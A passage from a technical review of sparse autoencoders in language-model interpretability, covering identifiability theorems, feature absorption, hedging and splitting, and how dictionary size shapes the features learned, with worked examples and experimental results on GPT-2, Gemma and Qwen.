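Cui and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem. If the atoms have inner products of zero or less, features almost never occur together and the SAE has as many latents as features, then $W = D^\top$ is the only minimum, up to the order of the latents. But the rotated SAE satisfies all these conditions and also has zero loss, so the theorem can't hold for every ReLU SAE without a penalty. TopK with $k = 1$ excludes the rotated SAE, which needs two latents for the activation $(1,0)$. The result on polygons has a similar exception. For the three atoms at 120 degrees, a ReLU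 SAE with a fourth latent can reconstruct everything, while $W = D^\top$ misses the activation in the table by 0.17.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) derives uniqueness from assumptions about the data instead of from the SAE loss. The codes must be non-negative with at most $s$ active features, where $s$ stays fixed as the number of features grows. The nonzero coefficients must not be too small on average, and the atoms must be nearly perpendicular. The strictest condition is that, among the activations that contain any given feature, the fraction that also contain any other given feature must be far below $1/\sqrt m$.

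Under these conditions, the matrix of codes has an approximate inverse. Multiplying the data by this inverse almost isolates each atom, so any two decompositions that meet the conditions nearly agree. Chen and colleagues allow the second decomposition to have more atoms than the true one, as long as it only splits each true atom into its own group of atoms (discussed in the later section on dictionary size). But the second decomposition must meet the same conditions, and training an SAE doesn't ensure that it does. Aharon and colleagues' theorem has the same weakness.

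In the running example, $1/\sqrt m$ is about 0.016. Even with random supports, the condition barely holds, because about 0.0095 of the activations that contain one feature also contain any particular other feature. Two related features that occur together a tenth of the time would violate it. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the worst co-occurrence rate approached $1/\sqrt m$.

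Tang and colleagues address non-uniqueness with feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls the encoder and decoder weights of a few latents towards directions known in advance. To test it, they created a benchmark of artificial activations with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, with each feature active about 1% of the time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it, and left out the features used as anchors.

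| Method | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs | 0% | 0% |

BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents over a batch, a Matryoshka SAE sums losses at several sparsity levels, and JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold. The ReLU SAE's average best similarity was 0.205, not far above the about 0.15 that 16,000 random directions would give. The choice of SAE therefore mattered much more than anchoring.

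The TopK SAEs do better than the theory predicts. About ten features are active at a time in this benchmark, whereas the approximation behind $\tilde L$ requires less than one on average. But the benchmark is easier than the running example, with 1.3 features per dimension instead of 5.3, and its features are unrelated.

The true features are unknown for image embeddings from CLIP, a model that links images and text, so Tang and colleagues used the average embedding of each ImageNet class instead. With 30 classes as anchors, the TopK SAE's average best similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.85. Part of this gain may come from a direction that all the class averages share, since pulling latents towards 30 of them would also bring those latents closer to the rest.

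### What training reaches

Even if the true features are the only optimum, they could be hard to find. Tang and colleagues show that $\tilde L$ is biconvex within any region of weights where each latent fires for a fixed set of features, meaning it is convex in either matrix when the other is fixed. Biconvex problems can have partial minima, where changing either matrix alone doesn't lower $\tilde L$.

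For example, take two features with the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an SAE with two latents and $k=1$. Suppose that the first latent fires for both features and has the decoder atom $(0.5, 0.5)$, while the second never fires. The average of the two atoms is the best decoder atom for this encoder, and no other encoder does better with this decoder. The loss is 1, although a perfect solution exists. Tang and colleagues prove that whenever an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that some latent gets more than one, a partial minimum with positive loss exists for that division. They link these minima to feature absorption, which the next section covers.

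A partial minimum may not trap training, because changing both matrices together may still lower the loss. Tang and colleagues have only indirect evidence from a real model. When they reset the latents that never fired in an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, its final loss was lower, but a lower loss doesn't show that the SAE found more true features.

Chen and colleagues prove a recovery result for sparse autoencoders with many latents initialised in random directions. They fix each latent's bias, a negative number added to its input, so that the latent fires on a fraction $p$ of activations. In each training step, a latent moves towards a weighted average of the activations on which it fires. If its direction is slightly closer to one atom than to the others, it fires more often on activations that contain that atom, so the average contains more of that atom. If the latent fires too often, activations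 without the atom dominate the average and the advantage disappears. If it fires too rarely, it receives almost no training signal.

The theorem requires $p$ to be well above the feature's frequency $f$, and well below both $nf$ and roughly $\sqrt f$. For a feature active on 1% of inputs in the running example, a latent must fire on between 1% and about 9% of inputs. With a suitable $p$ and enough latents, every feature has at least one latent almost exactly aligned with it after a fixed number of steps. This doesn't contradict O'Neill and colleagues' result, because the theorem covers the directions and not the codes.

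The proof needs strong simplifications. The atoms are random Gaussian vectors, the encoder and decoder share weights, and the SAE's output is so small that the latents don't affect each other. Without interaction, nothing stops many latents from learning the same feature, so the required width is very large:

$$\text{number of latents} \;\ge\; m \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/h^2} .$$

Here $h$ is the coefficient size that a feature reaches in a noticeable share of its activations, when codes have unit length. With 384 features, three equal coefficients and $p = 0.01$, $h^2$ is 1/3 and the formula requires 384 million latents. Simulations in which the latents did interact needed only about 1,000. With 40 equal coefficients, the formula requires about $10^{83}$ latents. It requires far fewer if every feature sometimes dominates its activation.

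**Group Bias Adaptation.** Features differ in frequency, so no single target frequency $p$ suits them all. Chen and colleagues divide the latents into groups with different targets, by default ten groups with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. Every 50 training steps, the method lowers the bias of latents that fire more often than their target and raises the bias of latents that almost never fire. In simulations with common and rare features, training with a single target missed many rare features once they occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. Training with groups still found a good share of the rare features when they occurred less than 0.1 times as often.

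On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method matched TopK in reconstruction at the same sparsity and did better than an L1 penalty. Chen and colleagues also compared three runs with different random seeds. More latents had close matches in every run with their method than with TopK, but the L1 method was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the top 200 or 33 of about 66,000 latents, ranked by how strongly or selectively they fired. Because the model's true features are unknown, the experiment tests whether the method is practical, not whether the theorem applies.

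### The assumptions compared

| Theorem | Active features | Atoms | SAE | True features are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Any combination of up to $k \ge 2$ | Overcomplete | One linear map and a threshold | Out of reach as exact codes |
| Cui and colleagues, closed form | Independent | Opposite pairs or regular polygons | Shared weights, no offset | An optimum |
| Cui and colleagues, sparse limit | Almost never two at once | Inner products of zero or less | Shared weights, no offset | An optimum, and the only one if $k = 1$ and no latents are spare |
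| Tang and colleagues | Almost never two at once | Little overlap | Separate weights, no offset | Near an optimum, but not the only one |
| Chen and colleagues, uniqueness | At most $s$, with rare co-occurrence | Nearly perpendicular | None | The only decomposition that meets the conditions, up to splitting |
| Chen and colleagues, training | As above, with similar frequencies | Random Gaussian | Shared weights, fixed bias, very wide | Reached by training |

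Of these results, only Chen and colleagues' training theorem guarantees that training finds the true features. It does not cover a standard TopK SAE, which has separate encoder and decoder weights and keeps only the $k$ largest latents. Its condition on co-occurrence also excludes most related concepts, such as a breed of dog and dogs in general, because the broader feature is present whenever the narrower one is.

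## Correlated and nested features

Chen and colleagues' training theorem excludes both merely correlated features and nested ones. A text that mentions Paris is more likely than most to mention France but need not do so, whereas every mention of a Labrador is a mention of a dog. What the activations determine about two related features depends on whether each ever occurs without the other.

### Features that always occur together

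If two features always occur together in the same proportion, the data determine only their weighted sum (see the section on unique dictionaries). Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare this to a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and could describe the view with one invented word, "sidewalktree". Using a single latent for both features also gives a lower L1 penalty. If the atoms are perpendicular with unit length and both coefficients are 1, the penalty is 2 for two latents and $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ for one latent along their sum.

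If the ratio of the coefficients varies, the activations spread over part of a plane. They determine the plane but still not the atoms. Let the atoms be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let the second coefficient range from half the first to twice the first. The activations fill the wedge between the directions $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Any two atoms in the plane that enclose this wedge can reproduce all the activations with nonnegative coefficients, and the pair with the lowest L1 penalty is $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, scaled to unit length. These atoms mark the extremes of the ratio, so collecting more data wouldn't move them. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with a true atom, so they could be mistaken for slightly noisy copies of the true atoms.

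### Correlated features in a narrow SAE

Hillar and Sommer's theorem allows strongly correlated features if each sometimes occurs alone, but it compares only dictionaries with the same number of atoms. An SAE probably has fewer latents than the network has features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that correlation then causes hedging, in which a latent that should represent one feature also includes part of another that has no latent of its own.

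They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular unit-length features. To see what to expect, suppose the latent fires with value 1 exactly when feature 1 is active. The offset that minimises the squared error is the average activation when the latent is off, and the best atom is the average when it is on, minus the offset:

$$d_1 + \big[\,P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\,\big]\, d_2 .$$

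Here $P(2 \mid 1)$ is the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is. The atom equals $d_1$ only if the two probabilities are equal, which means the features are independent. The table compares this formula with the results of the experiment, in which feature 1 was active on a quarter of inputs.

| Features | $P(2 \mid 1)$ | $P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$ | Predicted amount of $d_2$ | Trained latent |
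|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Only $d_1$, with $0.2\,d_2$ in the offset |
| Feature 2 only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | About a quarter as much $d_2$ as $d_1$ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Some $d_2$, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of $d_2$ |

The trained latent in the second row contains slightly more of $d_2$ than the formula predicts because its encoder also responds to feature 2. If the encoder and decoder share weights and there is no offset, the best atom has 0.24 times as much of $d_2$ as of $d_1$, which agrees with the experiment.

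The L1 penalty discourages mixing only in the third row, where feature 2 sometimes occurs alone. A latent that contains some of $d_2$ fires weakly on those inputs, which raises the penalty. In the second row feature 2 never occurs alone, so the mixture causes no extra firing, and in the last row the mixture makes the latent fire less. The reconstruction loss causes hedging because it is lower for an atom that captures two features imperfectly than for one that captures a single feature perfectly. With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both atoms in the positively and negatively correlated cases.

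To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues took trained SAEs, added 64 latents to each, and trained both the original and enlarged versions on 250 million more tokens. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, its atom should move along the new atoms. They measured this movement and subtracted the movement along random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the remaining movement was far larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, and it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested.

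In one case they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent fired on style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose atom changed most in the direction of the new latent's atom fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. Features related in this way should produce hedging. But the measure can't distinguish hedging from every other change. If an old latent had covered two unrelated kinds of input and a new latent took over one of them, the old latent's atom would also move.

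### A child that never occurs without its parent

An SAE with enough latents can separate correlated features, but extra latents alone don't settle the case in which feature $c$ (the child, such as Labradors) is active only when feature $p$ (the parent, such as dogs) is. For any number $\lambda$,

$$z_p d_p + z_c d_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, d_p + z_c\,(d_c - \lambda d_p) .$$

Expanding the right-hand side confirms this, since the two $\lambda z_c d_p$ terms cancel. The left-hand side uses the true atoms. The right-hand side keeps the parent's atom, changes the child's atom to $d_c - \lambda d_p$, and adds $\lambda z_c$ to the parent's coefficient whenever the child is active.

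For most pairs of features this change would make the codes less sparse, because any activation containing the child without the parent would need the parent's latent too, with coefficient $\lambda z_c$. If the child never occurs without the parent, there are no such activations, and the new codes have no more nonzero entries than the old ones. The only remaining constraint is that coefficients cannot be negative. If $r$ is the smallest ratio $z_p/z_c$ in any activation that contains the child, every $\lambda \ge -r$ satisfies this constraint, and all of these dictionaries fit the data equally well.

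The five-atom example with the missing pair is a case of this, with $d_1$ as the child, $d_2$ as the parent and $\lambda = 1$.

The sparsity penalty does distinguish between the members of the family. Suppose that the two atoms are perpendicular with unit length and that both coefficients are 1 whenever the features are active. For an activation that contains both, after rescaling the child's new atom to unit length, the L1 cost is

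$$(1 + \lambda) + \sqrt{1 + \lambda^2} .$$

| $\lambda$ | Parent's coefficient when the child is active | Child's atom before rescaling | Active latents | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $d_c - d_p$ | 2 | 3.41 |
| 0 | 1 | $d_c$ | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | $d_c + 0.5\,d_p$ | 2 | 1.62 |
| −1 | 0 | $d_c + d_p$ | 1 | 1.41 |

The L1 penalty falls steadily as $\lambda$ decreases, so minimizing it selects the smallest admissible value, which is −1 here. The same holds for atoms at any other angle, unless they are parallel. At $\lambda = -1$ the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is active, and the child's latent represents both directions, which is called feature absorption. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption still reduces the number of active latents from 2 to 1, so the SAE can use another latent to reconstruct something else. With a chain of three nested features,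 such as animal, dog and Labrador, absorption reduces the number from 3 to 1.

So the objective can have a single best dictionary that is not the true one. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds might both find the absorbed dictionary and agree perfectly. This would satisfy Nelson and colleagues' definition of identifiability but not Barez and colleagues'.

Complete absorption requires the ratio of the parent's coefficient to the child's to be the same in every activation. If the parent's coefficient varies between half the child's and twice the child's, the smallest admissible $\lambda$ is −0.5, and the parent's latent is zero only where the parent's coefficient is exactly half the child's. An SAE that is allowed some reconstruction error can still absorb the parent when the ratio varies a little.

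Peng and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, in which the child can be arbitrarily stronger than the parent. Then only $\lambda \ge 0$ is admissible, and for every such $\lambda$ both latents fire on exactly the same inputs as the true features. The data therefore determine when each feature is active and the direction of the parent, but not the direction of the child. Any of these dictionaries would work for detecting Labradors, but the choice matters for steering, which adds an atom to the activations to change the model's behaviour. With $\lambda = 1$, adding the Labrador atom would subtract as much of the dog direction as it added of the Labrador direction.

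If the parent never occurs alone either, the ambiguity can be larger. Suppose that every dog in the data is either a Labrador or a poodle, and that all coefficients are 1. The data then contain only $d_p + d_1$ and $d_p + d_2$, and replacing the atoms with $d_p + v$, $d_1 - v$ and $d_2 - v$ leaves these activations unchanged for any vector $v$. Two latents, one for each sum, can also represent the data without a latent for dogs, which is called feature splitting.

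### Absorption in the first-letter experiments

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered and named absorption. In their artificial data, four perpendicular features were active independently, one on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, and an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When they made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and so missed a fifth of the inputs it should have detected. The atom of the rarer feature's latent became the sum of the two true atoms. The other two latents didn't change.

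"A is for Absorption" tests sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a language model on a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. The paper gives Gemma-2-2b prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and asks for the first letter of another word. For each letter, it trains a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies the activation by a learned direction, and compares the probe with the most similar SAE latent. The SAEs have about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for this model. No SAE latent matched the probes' average F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

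In one SAE on layer 3, with an average of 59 active latents, a latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short". Another latent, which otherwise responded to spellings of the same word such as "SHORT", fired instead. The atom of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the activation as the main latent usually did.

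This matches the identity with a negative $\lambda$. The word "short" always starts with S, and in an early layer the activation for a single word probably varies little, so the ratio of the two coefficients is nearly constant.

We can't tell from the activations alone that the absorbed dictionary is wrong. A latent for "words starting with S, except *short*" is a legitimate atom if reconstruction and sparsity are the only criteria. To test which description the model uses, Chanin and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. On "short", removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they first took the S direction out of that latent's atom, removing the latent had no significant effect. So the later layers used the S direction in the "short" latent to spell the word, which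 is evidence that the parent feature, "starts with S", is real and that the SAE split it between latents.

"A is for Absorption" measures absorption using words for which a linear probe correctly identifies the first letter but every latent for that letter is silent. It counts a word as absorbed if removing one latent has a much larger effect than removing any other and that latent's atom has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The share of absorbed words rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs trained for the paper on small Qwen and Llama models.

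The measure's thresholds came from manual inspection, and it probably misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so changing the activation of the original word has little effect.

Features can also split without absorption. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L. This was less of a problem than absorption because a researcher can find both latents and combine them, whereas the exceptions to an absorbed latent look arbitrary.

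Changing an SAE's width doesn't remove both absorption and hedging, because absorption worsens as the SAE gets wider and hedging worsens as it gets narrower. Matryoshka SAEs, discussed in a later section, reduce absorption but hedge more, because their inner levels are in effect narrow SAEs.

Later work has tried to predict when each code is cheapest. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family such as fruit, with $q$ children active at once, and compares one latent along the shared direction with a separate latent for each child. It puts the boundary at a penalty of

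$$\frac{\alpha^2 q}{q - 1} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the part that distinguishes each child. A simple count gives the same formula. The shared latent leaves an error of $q\alpha^2$, and the separate latents use $q - 1$ more places, so the costs are equal when the penalty per active latent has this value. Above it, the shared latent is cheaper. *HiPACE* calls that outcome absorption too, although in this case the children lose their latents, while in the first-letter experiments the parent's latent had the gaps. With a single active child, both codes use one latent and the child's own latent has no error, so no penalty makes the shared latent cheaper.

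*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an SAE to learn pairs of parent and child features. Earlier methods looked for latents that fire only when another latent does, a pattern that absorption hides. Cao and colleagues add a condition on how the pair reconstructs the activations, and they report that their SAE learns such pairs much better than existing ones. Earlier toy studies also suggest that the standard design needs some change. According to the summary in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), ordinary SAEs recover the true atoms under favourable conditions but show absorption and splitting when the features form a hierarchy.

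### What every L1 optimum must satisfy

The calculation for nested features assumed that we knew the true features. Dorrell derives conditions that every local minimum must satisfy, whatever the data. The objective is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The coefficients are non-negative, the atoms have unit length, and the reconstruction includes an offset $b$. There is no encoder, so the coefficients for each activation can be optimized directly.

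For two latents, we can derive the condition from a small change of the same kind as the identity for nested features. Let $\epsilon$ be a small number and $s$ a constant, and make these replacements:

$$z_1 \to z_1 + \epsilon\,(z_2 - s), \qquad d_2 \to d_2 - \epsilon\, d_1, \qquad b \to b + \epsilon s\, d_1 .$$

The reconstruction stays exactly the same, so only the penalty matters. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the atoms and $\mathbb{E}[z_2]$ the average of the second coefficient over all activations. The new second atom has length of about $1 - \epsilon\cos\theta$, and rescaling it to unit length multiplies $z_2$ by that amount. The average sum of the coefficients therefore changes by

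$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[z_2]\left(1 - \cos\theta - \frac{s}{\mathbb{E}[z_2]}\right).$$

The constant $s$ has to keep the first coefficient from becoming negative where it was zero. If $\epsilon$ is positive, the best choice of $s$ is the smallest value that $z_2$ takes while latent 1 is off. If $\epsilon$ is negative, it is the largest such value. At an optimum, neither choice can lower the cost, so

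$$\frac{\min_{z_1 = 0} z_2}{\mathbb{E}[z_2]} \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\max_{z_1 = 0} z_2}{\mathbb{E}[z_2]} .$$

The same condition must hold with the two latents exchanged.

Dorrell proves the general version for any number of latents. Dividing each coefficient by its average and subtracting 1 gives the normalised code. For each atom $d$, the list of its negated cosine similarities with all the atoms must lie in the convex hull of the normalised codes of the activations on which latent $d$ is off, so it must be a weighted average of those codes.

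The table below shows what the condition for two latents allows when all active coefficients equal 1. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, except the parent in the fourth row, which is active on 5%.

| Pair | Range of $z_2/\mathbb{E}[z_2]$ while latent 1 is off | Angles allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 to 100 | Any |
| Mutually exclusive | 0 to 100 | Any |
| Always together | 0 only | Only identical atoms |
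| Nested (latent 1 is the parent, latent 2 the child) | 0 only | Only identical atoms |

Since $1 - \cos\theta$ is at most 2, independent and mutually exclusive features easily satisfy the condition when they are rare. Nested features can't satisfy it, because the child is always off when the parent is off, and the condition then requires $1 - \cos\theta = 0$. A dictionary with separate atoms for a parent and its child therefore can't be an optimum of this objective if the child's latent never fires without the parent's.

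Absorption solves this by making the latents mutually exclusive, so that one fires for Labradors and the other for all other dogs. Splitting does the same with one latent per breed. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". To test the theory, Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries on artificial data, varying the angle between the true atoms. The learned latents mixed the features only where the condition predicted they would.

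With more than two latents, every pair can pass while the group fails. For mutually exclusive categories that are sometimes all inactive, the condition for atom $d$ is

$$\sum_{j \ne d} q_j\,(1 - \cos\theta_{dj}) \le 1 ,$$

where $q_j$ is the frequency of category $j$. Take three categories that each cover 30% of inputs, and suppose that the second and third atoms both have a cosine similarity of −0.9 with the first. Each pair contributes 0.57, which is allowed, but the total is 1.14. If the other categories together cover at most half of the inputs, whichever atom we choose, the condition holds for every arrangement of the atoms.

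A second condition covers features that the dictionary leaves out. An optimal dictionary that has an atom for dogs but none for Labradors must mix the Labrador direction into the dog atom, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This is the same hedging effect, derived here for an L1 objective with any number of latents. A missing feature that varies widely while each latent is off can stay in the reconstruction error without affecting the atoms.

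### Testing the condition on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the condition on an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on the 768-dimensional activations entering layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The test used about 65,000 tokens from the same collection of web text as the training data. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of the tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs and still no violations.

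To see whether anything could fail the test, Dorrell applied the same SAE to the activations of other layers on the same text. The table also gives the share of variance the SAE fails to reconstruct. A share above 1 means the SAE does worse than always predicting the average activation.

| Layer | Unexplained variance | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
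| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

All the violations were new strict hierarchies. One latent was the parent in 18 of the 22 violating pairs at layer 6. At layer 8 it fired on 6% to 38% of the tokens in the first 40 positions of a text and almost never later. At layer 6 it fired on every token in those positions, so other latents that fire only early in a text became its children.

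Changing the text had a similar effect. The SAE had no violating pairs on English Wikipedia but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that responded to foreign words inside English text fired so widely on French or German that it became the parent of latents for ordinary grammar. In the original English text, one of those grammar latents had fired 2,129 times, 2,115 of them while the supposed parent was off. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of one that had fired on islands and beaches in the training text.

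The condition on missing features gave similar results. Dorrell computed the smallest penalty at which the SAE would satisfy the condition and divided it by the penalty used in training, so a ratio above 1 means the SAE violates it. The ratio was between 0.19 and 0.35 on the training text and on Wikipedia in all three languages, and between 1.0 and 1.9 on code.

These results are evidence that the SAE came close to an optimum on its own data, but much weaker evidence that its latents are the true features. Every optimum must meet the condition, but a dictionary of absorbed features meets it and a dictionary of true nested features does not. If GPT-2 small represents dogs and Labradors along separate directions, an SAE can meet the condition only by distorting at least one of them. The absence of violations among 14 million pairs is therefore what we would expect if absorption occurred throughout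 the dictionary.

The test also misses hierarchies that are almost strict. Dorrell points out that a single token on which the child is active and the parent is off can be enough for a pair to pass. If the child is active on 1% of tokens and the atoms are perpendicular, the child's coefficient on that token needs to be only 1% of its usual size. Suppose the child's coefficient is 1 whenever it is active, and the parent's coefficient is 1 in every activation that contains the child except one, where it is 0.05. The true atoms fail the test because the child never occurs alone. But the identity with $\lambda = -0.05$ turns the parent's latent off in that activation, so the new pair passes, even though the child's new atom has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the true one. The theorem therefore excludes exactly nested latents but allows latents that no experiment could tell apart from them.

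The results on other layers show that the test detects little. At layers 7 and 9, the SAE left about twice as much variance unexplained as at layer 8, but there were no violations. Even at layer 4, where it left three quarters of the variance unexplained, only 146 pairs failed.

Most of the test covered only pairs. For larger groups, Dorrell chose the 25 latents that came closest to failing and tested each against up to 100 others. No group failed on the training text. On code, 2 of the 25 latents failed, in groups of 20 to 25 latents. Every pair in those groups passed comfortably. An exhaustive search might find failing groups like these on the training text too.

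Finally, a dictionary can pass because no small change improves it, even though a large change would. Suppose an SAE has two latents, and the parent and child features are perpendicular with coefficients of 1. In 99 activations the child occurs with the parent, in one it occurs alone, and in many others the parent occurs alone. The true dictionary passes because of the single exception. The absorbed dictionary lowers the L1 norm by 0.59 on each of the 99 activations, or about 58 in total. It reconstructs the exception with a squared error of 0.5, but its total loss is still lower whenever the penalty exceeds about 0.009 per unit of coefficient. Training might end at either dictionary, depending on where it starts. The best dictionary also depends on how many latents the SAE has. With a third latent, it could represent the parent, the child and their combination separately, with a lower loss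 than either dictionary.

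## Dictionary size and the number of features

The uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries with the same number of atoms $m$ and the same limit $k$ on active atoms. Nobody knows either number for a real model, so researchers choose both. The choice matters because the best dictionary can change when an SAE has one more latent, as the last example showed. If a model has a definite set of features, SAEs of different sizes should agree on at least part of it.

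### Splitting and composition

Researchers see feature splitting when they compare SAEs of different sizes. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that a small SAE's latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into three latents in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. A later Anthropic study found a different effect, in which a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent at all.

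*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) introduces a test for each effect. It defines a set of features as canonical if the set is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature breaks down into simpler ones.

**Stitching** tests whether an SAE's dictionary is complete. Leask and colleagues take a latent from a larger SAE, add its contribution to the output of a smaller SAE, and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is novel, meaning it carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the sum counts it twice.

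The experiments used eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and two of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. A GPT-2 latent counted as novel if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom of the smaller SAE, a rule that avoided testing every combination. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

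This is weak evidence against a canonical set, because a dictionary of 768 atoms would be incomplete in any model with thousands of features, even if every atom were correct. Whether the latents of large SAEs are atomic matters more.

A larger SAE dictionary can be sparser without recovering the network's features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. An SAE with six latents, one for each feature, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, needs only one, which also lowers the L1 penalty. But none of its latents represents a single colour or shape.

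**Meta-SAEs** test for such compositions. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 atoms of a large GPT-2 SAE and trained a second SAE to reconstruct them instead of activations. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, of which an average of four were active per atom. The atom for an Albert Einstein latent decomposed into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. To test the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

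The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-SAE atom with the closest atom from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the large SAE's atoms, so much of a typical atom is not a combination of the 2,304 parts, and the remainder could be a feature of its own. Absorption would also produce an Einstein latent that contains the direction for scientists if the network had separate directions for Einstein and scientists.

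Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a canonical set of features and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical features exist.

### Unlimited latents under an L1 penalty

Splitting may continue however large the dictionary gets. Dorrell analyzes the case of unlimited latents using a 2008 result by Francis Bach, Julien Mairal and Jean Ponce. The penalty is $2\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients, where $\lambda$ is now a fixed weight.

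Suppose that an SAE reconstructs an activation as $b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, with unit-length atoms. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2\| \le z_1 + z_2 ,$$

with equality only if the atoms point the same way or one coefficient is zero. A single new atom along the sum therefore gives the same reconstruction for a lower penalty. With 40 perpendicular atoms and coefficients of 1, the sum of the coefficients falls from 40 to $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. If latents cost nothing, the optimum has one atom for each direction in which an activation lies from the offset $b$.

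Activations on the same ray from $b$ share an atom. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four latents fired, one for each arm. Activations within $\lambda$ of $b$ need no atom. If the remaining error on an activation has length $r$, adding an atom along that error with coefficient $c$ changes the cost from $r^2$ to $(r-c)^2 + 2\lambda c$, which is lower for small $c$ only if $r > \lambda$.

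When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. In one dimension, this explains why frequently active SAE latents often come in pairs with opposite atoms. If a variable is at its minimum more than half of the time, the median equals that minimum, and one latent covers all the other values. Otherwise the data lie on both sides of the median, which requires two latents with opposite atoms.

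The L1 objective doesn't determine how many features there are, because adding latents lowers the loss until the dictionary has one atom for each activation direction in the training set. In the running example, almost no two activations with 40 varying coefficients lie on the same ray, so a training set of $5 \times 10^8$ tokens would support about $5 \times 10^8$ atoms.

### The wrong number of active atoms

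A fixed $k$ causes a different problem. If $k$ is too large, every dictionary fits, as we saw in the first section. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that the wrong number of active latents leads to incorrect features.

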